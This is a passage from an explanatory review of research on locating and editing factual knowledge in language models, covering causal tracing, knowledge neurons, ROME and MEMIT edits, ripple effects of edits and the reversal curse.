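Tracing gave different results for spoken prompts. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, traced 350 facts in a model in which an audio encoder feeds a language model. The effects were spread over both parts, and in the encoder they were larger at the first word of the subject than at the last. The researchers conclude that both parts encode facts. Tracing alone can't establish that, because an encoder that only recognized the spoken name would also have a large effect.

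### Knowledge neurons

A rival method looks for individual neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence. It has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons in each. To score a neuron, they raised its activity from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ in small steps and added up the changes in the probability $P$ of the right answer:

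$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w} \, d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0).$$

With everything else fixed, the right-hand side is the drop in the answer's probability when this neuron's activation is set to zero. This score measures the effect of removing one part of a normal run, whereas causal tracing restores one part of a corrupted run.

Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score for a prompt and did so in most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

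The effects on the answers are real, but the study's design partly shaped the other results. Dai and colleagues adjusted their cutoff until the average number of neurons for each relation fell between two and five, so finding so few is not much of a discovery. They also examined only neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, so they could not have found an early site at the subject. That may be why they found facts in the top layers, while Meng and colleagues found them in the middle layers.

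In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. BERT had to choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural words. Both were in the same layers as the neurons for facts and about as sharply localized. Silencing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely, which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting".

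Silencing these neurons shifted probabilities but changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. Attempts to change factual answers were not reliably more successful. In earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

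That conclusion goes further than the grammar results support, because a model could store facts and grammatical habits in the same kind of neuron. But the results do undermine a common inference from these experiments. Finding a handful of influential neurons is weak evidence that a model has learned more than an association between strings, because a habit of putting certain words together produces the same finding.

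### Rewording the question

If a fact has one location, rewording the question shouldn't move it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for running such experiments and used it to trace a single fact about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt that the model completes with "Paris" | Layer picked out by tracing |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
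| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

Two wordings of the fact about the Space Needle led to different layers, 18 and 14. These are a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues note that the results tended to fall in the same broad region, but the variation makes it harder to choose a single layer to edit. The most important token can vary too. It is usually the last token of the name, but Meng and colleagues show traces in which it is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

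Knowledge neurons depend even more on wording. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched for neurons separately for each wording of a fact and measured what share of them turned up for more than one wording. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the researchers' threshold for consistency with all three search methods. On average, about 3% of the neurons for those facts turned up for more than one wording, and under 20% for the other facts.

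They then tried to erase inconsistent facts by setting the weights of the neurons for one wording to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, erasure scored 0.34 for that wording and 0.04 for the others. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues propose query localization, in which the neurons depend on the question rather than the fact, and attention selects which ones become active. The searches could also find different neurons each time because they are unreliable. The erasure results are stronger evidence against this than the agreement between the three methods, which only partly addresses it because all three are variants of the score that Dai and colleagues used.

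Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) provide better evidence in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They compared formats such as open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each fact and format, they trained a filter to find attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed for that fact in that format and for little else. In a typical case, they tested the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-2 on countries' official languages. Removing these components cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

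A search that rewards separateness will tend to find whatever separate components exist, so this result doesn't show how much the formats share. But Elhelo and colleagues also followed a newer OLMo model through its training. In 47.9% of cases where the model could already give a fact in one format and was generally competent at another, it still could not give the fact in the second.

These models seem to use partly separate components even for two questions that start from the same subject. That makes it look less likely that they store a fact in a form that doesn't depend on the question's direction, although none of these experiments reversed a question.

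### Changing the damage

The results of tracing also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment on 145 pairs of prompts. They replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. The clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap, depending on how many layers they restored together.

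Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise has effects beyond hiding the subject, because a model never encounters such vectors in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean prompts, certain attention heads in a smaller GPT-2 model gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. With a swap, the heads worked normally. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

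Restoring several MLP layers together and measuring success by probability also made the early site look sharper. Restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the subject's last token had 4.33 times the effect of its middle tokens as measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as measured by the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers.

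Probabilities exaggerate some differences because they don't rise evenly with scores. With only two possible answers, raising the right answer's score from 4 points behind to 2 points behind lifts its probability from 2% to 12%, and the next 2 points lift it to 50%. Some newer work therefore uses the gap in scores. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. It compares the scores for Virginia and Milan as the location of Virginia State Route 33.

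The result also depends on which words the researchers corrupt. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports traces that corrupt the words for the relation instead of the subject, and in these the decisive position is the last token of the relation. This is expected, because such experiments can only find the parts of a model that process the difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Corrupting the subject will therefore lead researchers to wherever the model processes the subject.

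### Averages and single facts

Defenders of tracing can reply that single traces are noisy but averages over many facts are much steadier, and there is good evidence for this. In the data from Meng and colleagues, the differences between the peaks and their surroundings were statistically clear over 1,000 facts. The early site still appeared when they used two other kinds of noise, and when they damaged the token after the subject as well as the subject itself. Park and Jo found the same region with two other methods, one of which disabled MLP layers.

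This is a reasonable defense of the claim that models tend to process subjects in a certain region, but a poor defense of the claim that tracing locates a particular fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best ten-layer stretch of MLP contributions separately for each fact, restoring it raised the probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%. Restoring the single place that worked best across all the facts raised it to only 15.0%. Part of that gap comes from picking the luckiest result out of many, but the important place probably also differs from fact to fact.

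Averaging also removes only random error. If noise inflates the peak in every trace, it inflates the average just as much.

### What "located here" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase for three claims. "The fact is located in layer 15" may mean that information needed for the answer passes through the model's state at that layer, that the layer's weights produce the answer, or that only those weights produce it, so that removing them would remove the fact.

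Causal tracing directly supports the claim that information passes through a particular state. If restoring one state brings back "Seattle", that state carried enough information to recover the answer, at least in a damaged run of that prompt.

Restoring a state gives much weaker support to the claim that particular weights produce the answer, because the state depends on all the layers before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The model needs both components, but restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" and restoring only the head's output does not.

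The experiment with frozen MLP contributions and the deletions by Geva, Bastings and colleagues are together fairly strong evidence that the middle and lower MLP layers, as a group, contribute heavily to producing facts. They don't narrow the source to one layer, let alone a particular set of weights.

Tracing does not support the claim that only these weights produce the answer, because it tests whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer. To test whether the answer depends on that state, researchers have to put a damaged version of it into a clean run. Even then, a backup component may take over and hide the effect of the damage.

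Recent evidence suggests the claim is usually false. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They passed the model's representation of Merkel through only a few chosen layers, and filled the layers in between with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the skipped layers.

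Hochman and colleagues skipped as many layers as they could. For most facts, the model still needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. When the researchers extended the search into later layers, they usually found at least one other set that also produced the answer, typically a longer and deeper one. The model may never use this second set unless something blocks the first, and the two may share some layers. Damage to one set may therefore not stop the model from recalling the fact.

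Tracing alters a model's temporary states but not its weights. Researchers have to change particular weights to find out whether those weights produce an answer, as Meng and colleagues then did with an editing method called ROME.

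## Editing a fact, and whether location helps

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that a model gives a new answer about one fact. Meng and colleagues designed it mainly to test their account of how models store facts. If a middle MLP layer works as a key-value memory, adding a new pair should change the model's answers about one subject, however the question is worded, without changing its answers about other subjects.

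### Deriving the edit

ROME changes the second of the layer's two matrices, $W$, which turns keys into values. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the layer, and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the matrix with the smallest total squared error, $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$. To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$, they look for a matrix $\hat{W}$ that solves

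$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

The condition on the right stores the new fact exactly, and the minimization keeps the disturbance to the other facts as small as possible.

Setting the derivative of the error to zero shows that the old matrix satisfies $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. The condition adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, so the new matrix satisfies $\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, gives $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Therefore

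$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where the formula for $\Lambda$ comes from putting the new matrix into the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$.

The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the value we want minus the value the layer returns now. The row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$ determines how much of that change each input receives. $C$ records which directions the stored keys use most, and multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller for inputs in those directions. The denominator scales the result so that $k_*$ receives the full change. A column multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to detect which layer someone has edited.

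In the two-fact memory from earlier, France had the key $(1, 0)$ and the value $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Paris, and Japan had the key $(0, 1)$. Suppose we want France to return $(0, 1)$ instead, standing for Lyon. The two keys are perpendicular and have length one, so $C$ is the identity matrix and drops out. The gap is $(0, 1) - (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.6, 0.2)$, and the edit is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.8 \\ 1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

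France's key now returns $(0, 1)$, while Japan's still returns $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the value for Tokyo.

$C$ matters when keys overlap, as they do in real models. Suppose the memory also held a third fact under the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. The edit above would apply 80% of France's change to that fact too. Recomputing $C$ with all three keys replaces the row $(1, 0)$ with roughly $(1, -0.35)$. The third fact now receives 59% of the change and Japan receives −35%. This lowers the total squared disturbance from 0.64 to 0.47 times the squared size of the change, which is the smallest total the condition allows.

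To find the key $k_*$ in a language model, Meng and colleagues run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and average the layer's keys at the name's last token. To find the value $v_*$, they search for an output vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer while barely changing its predictions after "[subject] is a". The key therefore represents only the subject, while the value represents the relation and the object together. They estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has a list of the keys stored during training.

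*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduces MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first calculates the total change needed at layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of that change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. ROME requires an edit to fit the new fact exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the combined error on old and new facts, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains.

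### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The rewording score applies the same test to other phrasings. The specificity score uses similar subjects for which the original answer is correct, and counts how often that answer still beats the false one. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

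| | Success | Rewording | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary training also changed most answers about similar subjects, and editing knowledge neurons had little effect. ROME did well on all three measures. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still gave astronomy as the physicist Robert Millikan's field. This is roughly how a directed association should behave, since the new fact is attached to a representation of Curie rather than to one string of words.

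The scoring is somewhat lenient, because the false answer only has to be more probable than the true one, not the model's top choice. The false answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 points on reworded prompts.

ROME does not scale. After 10,000 successive edits to GPT-J, it scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than choosing at random between the two answers. MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7% on the same measures.

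Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and token positions. It worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Results on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to the early site that causal tracing had found. They took this as confirmation that facts are stored there. But they had averaged both the tracing and the editing results over many facts, and these averages can agree even if tracing reveals nothing about any particular fact.

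### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison for individual facts, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then edited the same fact separately at nine layers between the first and the last. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so an edit that raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would score 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875.

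The strength of a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation, −0.13, with how well an edit at that layer worked. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. It should have been positive if tracing shows where a fact is stored and the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although ROME and MEMIT can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9.

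Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in ROME's success they could predict. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of it, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

That figure probably overstates the case, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The edits nearly always worked, which left tracing little to predict. But the same pattern held for methods and tasks with more varied results. The researchers compared ROME, MEMIT, and further training of either one layer or five adjacent layers, with a limit on how far the weights could move. They applied each method to five tasks, here illustrated with a prompt about the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid:

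| Task | What the edit tries to do |
|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing was nearly useless even for erasing or amplifying a fact, which ought to benefit most from knowing where the fact is. The relationship was clearest in Fact Forcing with further training, where tracing added about 3 points. That effect was statistically significant but small, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

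Hase and colleagues included Fact Forcing, which has little practical use, because it copies the conditions of causal tracing. By comparing it with the other tasks, they concluded that the noisy input was responsible for the relationship. Tracing may therefore partly measure how a model handles a damaged subject, a concern Zhang and Nanda also raised about noise.

The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, another dataset, measures of rewording and specificity, and a tracing method that sets states to zero. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on other models agrees. These findings don't contradict the average tracing results. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works best. Their result is evidence against using a fact's own trace to decide which layer to edit.

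### Why edits work in the "wrong" layers

One explanation is that tracing finds states that the information passes through on its way to the answer, not where the information is stored. This fits the results for Fact Forcing and the way the peak moved when Benz and colleagues reworded a question. It also explains why tracing fails to predict the best layer to edit, but not why ROME succeeded at almost every layer. If each fact were stored in a single layer that tracing missed, ROME should have succeeded there and failed elsewhere.

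Perhaps many layers each contribute part of a fact, so that an edit to any of them could change the answer. Hochman and colleagues' finding that different sets of layers can produce the same answer supports this. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives less direct support. They taught Llama 3.1 8B new facts by training small add-on matrices in the early, middle or late layers, or in all of them. Training all the layers worked best, with 89.6% accuracy on direct and reworded questions. Among the single regions, the late layers did best and the early ones did poorly. Training all the layers also adjusts more weights, but the pattern mostly held when they equalized the number of weights trained. Still, the layers where new training most easily adds a fact may not be the ones where the original training stored facts.

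A result from Hase and colleagues suggests that spread-out storage isn't the whole explanation. They repeated the analysis on facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so that a five-layer edit could cover the entire region. Tracing predicted editing success no better than before. Someone defending the explanation could reply that the trace only made those facts look concentrated, but they would then have to give up tracing as a guide to storage.

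The remaining possibility is that an edit overrides a fact without rewriting it. ROME's procedure makes this likely. It searches for $v_*$ with the rest of the model in place, so the new vector only has to outweigh whatever the other layers contribute. The update replaces the edited layer's old value for that key, $Wk_*$, with $v_*$, but leaves any contribution from other layers intact.

This would explain why the choice of layer matters so little, provided that later layers can still use the new vector. Hase and colleagues favor this explanation but note that reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters should matter a good deal. They left the question open. If edits do override facts, the old answer should still be present somewhere in the edited model.

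### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, looked for the old answer in edited versions of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They trained the models further to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, for example from basketball to baseball, updating only selected parts of each model. They chose one set of weights by causal tracing. To choose another set with the same number of weights, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer, and selected the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply. These should be the layers that retrieve the sport, as in the enrichment step that Geva, Bastings and colleagues described.

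After the edits guided by tracing, classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. When the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts about the other half came back. After edits to the lookup layers, only about 20% came back, and classifiers could read the new sport early in the network.

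The new answers also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other way. Guo and colleagues found a similar advantage on CounterFact, where they chose the lookup layers by measuring which MLP layers fed the components that extract the answer. On the sports facts, the advantage nearly disappeared when they reassigned every player of one sport to golf.

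These experiments are good evidence that an edit can override a fact and leave it recoverable. They used further training instead of ROME, so they don't prove that ROME does the same, although earlier work that Guo and colleagues cite also recovered original answers from edited models' internal states. The experiments also show that location can matter a great deal when the test checks that the old answer is gone as well as that the new one appears. Tracing mostly led to the parts that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and changing those parts left the retrieval intact.

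Guo and colleagues, however, found the layers where a model looks up a whole class of facts, rather than the location of an individual fact, and then let training determine which weights to change. This localization is coarser than inferring where a fact is stored from a single trace, but more defensible.

### Locate-then-edit methods in 2026

Researchers still describe many editing methods as "locate-then-edit", but the locating is often little more than choosing a region once per model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the mainstream practice as editing the second matrix of early MLP layers, with the key taken from the subject's last token. *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to choose the region. It averages traces over 100 prompts and selects the block of adjacent layers with the largest total effect. The choice isn't stable even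 within a model family. Training Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the peak effect from layer 8 to layer 14.

Others have stopped using tracing to choose layers. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* uses gradients, which estimate how small changes to each layer would affect the old and new answers. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not exactly match them, so they chose layers by trying them out. They also found that editing the right layers was not enough. In diffusion models, edits with one-token answers worked well, but edits with longer answers such as "Inter Miami" often failed. The edit had prepared the model to fill in a fully blank answer, but in practice the model fills in some words first and then continues from a half-finished answer. Including half-finished answers in the calculation largely solved the problem without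 changing the layers edited.

Tracing does seem to help in some recent work. Chung and colleagues report that in their model for spoken prompts, edits worked better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects, though they compared only a few configurations. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with rules instead of single facts. In GPT-J, tracing effects were largest in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of it, so the method edits both groups of layers.

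The gains from choosing which layers to edit can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Google's Gemma 3. Always editing the last three layers gave a success rate of 94.77%, layers chosen by tracing gave 95.22%, and choosing layers separately for each input gave 96.00%. On a harder test of whether edits carried over to related questions, the scores were 70.90%, 75.01% and 76.25%, in the same order.

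For keeping a model up to date, the number of edits that pile up is a bigger problem than where they are made. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one after another, using MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method that only allows changes that preserve existing keys' outputs. Both methods broke down after about 2,000 edits, and the model also lost general language ability. When the researchers calculated all 10,000 edits together, the model held up. They then derived a way to add edits one at a time while keeping a running total of all the keys edited so far. In theory, this gives exactly the same weights as the joint calculation.

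### Consequences that don't follow

Changing one fact in the world usually changes others. If Lionel Messi joins a team in another country, he probably moves there. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edited models reflect such consequences. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and asked only about facts the model could recall before the edit.

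For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, their six tests are:

- logical consequences, such as that the new sibling is also a sibling of Prince;
- two-step questions that go on from the new answer, such as the profession of Prince's sibling;
- two-step questions that start elsewhere, such as the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records;
- the same question under another name, Prince Roger Nelson;
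- other correct answers that should remain, such as his sister Tyka Nelson;
- other facts about him that should stay the same, such as who his mother was.

Average scores for ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model. Edits carried over well to other names, scoring at least 86.8% in every setting, but scores on the other tests were much lower. In GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each kind of two-step question. Popular subjects were especially difficult. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because changing a fact about a well-known subject affects more other facts.

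GPT-2 also kept only 37.6% of the other facts about the subject after a ROME edit. ROME's specificity score is higher, at 75.4%, but it covers facts about different subjects. The derivation suggests that facts about the same subject fare worse because ROME replaces the layer's entire output for the subject's key, including whatever it contributed to the subject's other attributes. The only explicit protection for those attributes is that the search takes into account what the model predicts after "[subject] is a".

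Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The models gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or something like "unknown". So an edit often damages neighboring facts instead of leaving them out of date.

Larger models did better, but the best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by an average of more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and by 29 points in the first LLaMA model (7 billion). The models could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in their context. Logical consequences remain the hardest category according to *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to edit them along with the original fact.

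### Edits in one direction

Meng and colleagues reported from the start that ROME's edits are directional. Changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" takes two edits. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured how completely the reverse direction fails. In one of their examples, an edit makes Paris the capital of England, and the reverse question asks for the capital of England. They used open questions only for relations with a single correct reverse answer, and checked that the model gave the original answer, London, before the edit. A yes-or-no version asks whether the capital of England is Paris. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

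| Method | Edited statement | Reworded | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69 | 92.71 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| MEMIT | 97.72 | 92.81 | 0.19 | 28.88 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 91.41 | 0.88 | 30.24 |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 97.99 | 93.45 | 51.78 | 76.83 |

The yes-or-no scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer is always "yes". A model would also score above zero if it had merely become more likely to say yes, or had linked the two names loosely.

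The open questions are also harder than an ordinary reversal. After the edit, the model still has its old fact that London is the capital of England, and the reverse answer has to displace it. Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model succeeded only about half the time, whereas GPT-3 reversed invented statements in its prompt almost perfectly. In most of the failures sampled, the model returned to its original answer.

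Competition from the old fact can't explain everything, though. Xu and colleagues also measured the probability of the desired reverse answer, which could have risen without making it the most likely answer. With most methods, it stayed the same or fell. The probability of the original answer hardly changed.

ROME's formula predicts this. The update multiplies any incoming key $k$ by the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, where $k_*$ represents Paris. A question about England produces a different key at the last token of "England". If the two keys barely overlap, the product is close to zero and the layer returns almost the same output as before.

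Edits that change the forward answer but not the reverse one show that researchers can add a directed association to a model, but they don't show that the model originally stored facts in one direction only. If an edit rewrote the stored fact and the reverse answer stayed the same, the two directions would have to depend on different weights. But if the edit only overrides the fact, a direction-neutral representation could remain, and the model could still use it to answer reverse questions but not forward ones.

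The problem also affects diffusion models, which, unlike models that read from left to right, can fill in a blank on either side of a statement. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit fitted to one key may fail to take effect when the question comes from the other side. Its remedy, Multi-View Edit, takes keys from both sides of the statement and stores the new fact under each.

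## Experiments that revealed the reversal curse

ROME fits a few weights to a single prompt, so the method itself could explain why its edits work in only one direction. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model that learns a fact through ordinary training on text can recall it in reverse. They used GPT-3, GPT-4 and Meta's first Llama models, all since replaced by newer models. They found that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn to answer questions that require "B is A", and they called this failure the reversal curse.

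### Invented celebrities

For the main experiment, GPT-4 generated fictional celebrities, so no model could have seen them in earlier training. Daphne Barrington, for example, directed "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Each description fitted only one person. The training text always gave the name first for 30 of the people and the description first for another 30. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact had 30 wordings for each order in which it appeared, making 3,600 short documents in total.

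The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents, which means that they trained the finished model a little further. They then asked it about the facts that had appeared in only one order, using new wordings. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave the right answer this often, in percent:

| Order in the training text | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
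| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match. A long description is harder to match exactly than a name.

A model could have learned something about the reverse direction without learning enough to make the right name its top answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training text. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In one run of the largest model, the correct name had a typical probability of about 1 in 35,000 and the random name about 1 in 29,000. With only 30 facts, the test could have missed a small effect, but the random name was slightly more probable on average in 11 of the 12 runs.

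This result is more informative than the near-zero scores, because if the model had partly learned the reverse fact, the right name should have become at least slightly more probable. The model may still encode the fact in a way these probabilities don't reveal, since they measure only what it is likely to produce.

### What did not help

Berglund and colleagues tried hard to make the models generalize. None of the following raised reverse accuracy above chance:

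- other training settings, with 20 combinations for the smallest GPT-3 and 12 for a Llama model with 7 billion weights;
- larger models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights;
- the 30 facts given in both orders, which could have taught the model that facts of this kind are reversible;
- many wordings of each fact;
- a larger set of 40,000 documents, after which the smallest GPT-3 answered 99.9% of forward questions about the description-first facts and none of the reverse ones;
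- prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains only some extra vectors placed before the prompt.

They acknowledged that a list like this can't prove that no setup would work. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since found one that partly works. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, they changed the training data in a way that raised a model with 1 billion weights from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks.

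The list also leaves out an obvious remedy, which is to train on the text in reverse order as well. Several people suggested this in the discussion of *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a LessWrong post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues. The researchers replied that they expected it to work but that it would sidestep their question, which was whether a model would infer "B is A" without having seen any text in that order. The reversal curse is therefore a claim about what models infer from one-way text, and it doesn't rule out their holding a fact in both directions.

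Another participant cited a blog post where a similar experiment had apparently succeeded with Tom Cruise in place of an invented name. But that experiment trained the model on only one name, so it may have made the model more likely to produce "Tom Cruise" after any prompt. This is why the comparison with a random name matters.

### Does "A is B" imply "B is A"?

Some readers objected that the models were right not to reverse the statements. "The apple is red" doesn't make "red is the apple" true, and "is" has many meanings in English. A cautious learner might wait for evidence that a particular statement can be reversed.

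This objection is weak because, unlike the statement about the apple, each description in the experiment picked out exactly one person. Even a cautious learner should therefore have raised the probability of the right name a little. GPT-3 also reversed such statements almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, so it could evidently treat this kind of "is" as reversible.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes, from 7 to 30 billion weights, on instructions for answering questions instead of statements using "is". One set had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other had the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". Each set covered 1,100 pairs, such as a question about a favorite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included the question followed by its answer,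 as an example of following the instruction. The researchers then asked the models the other 100 questions.

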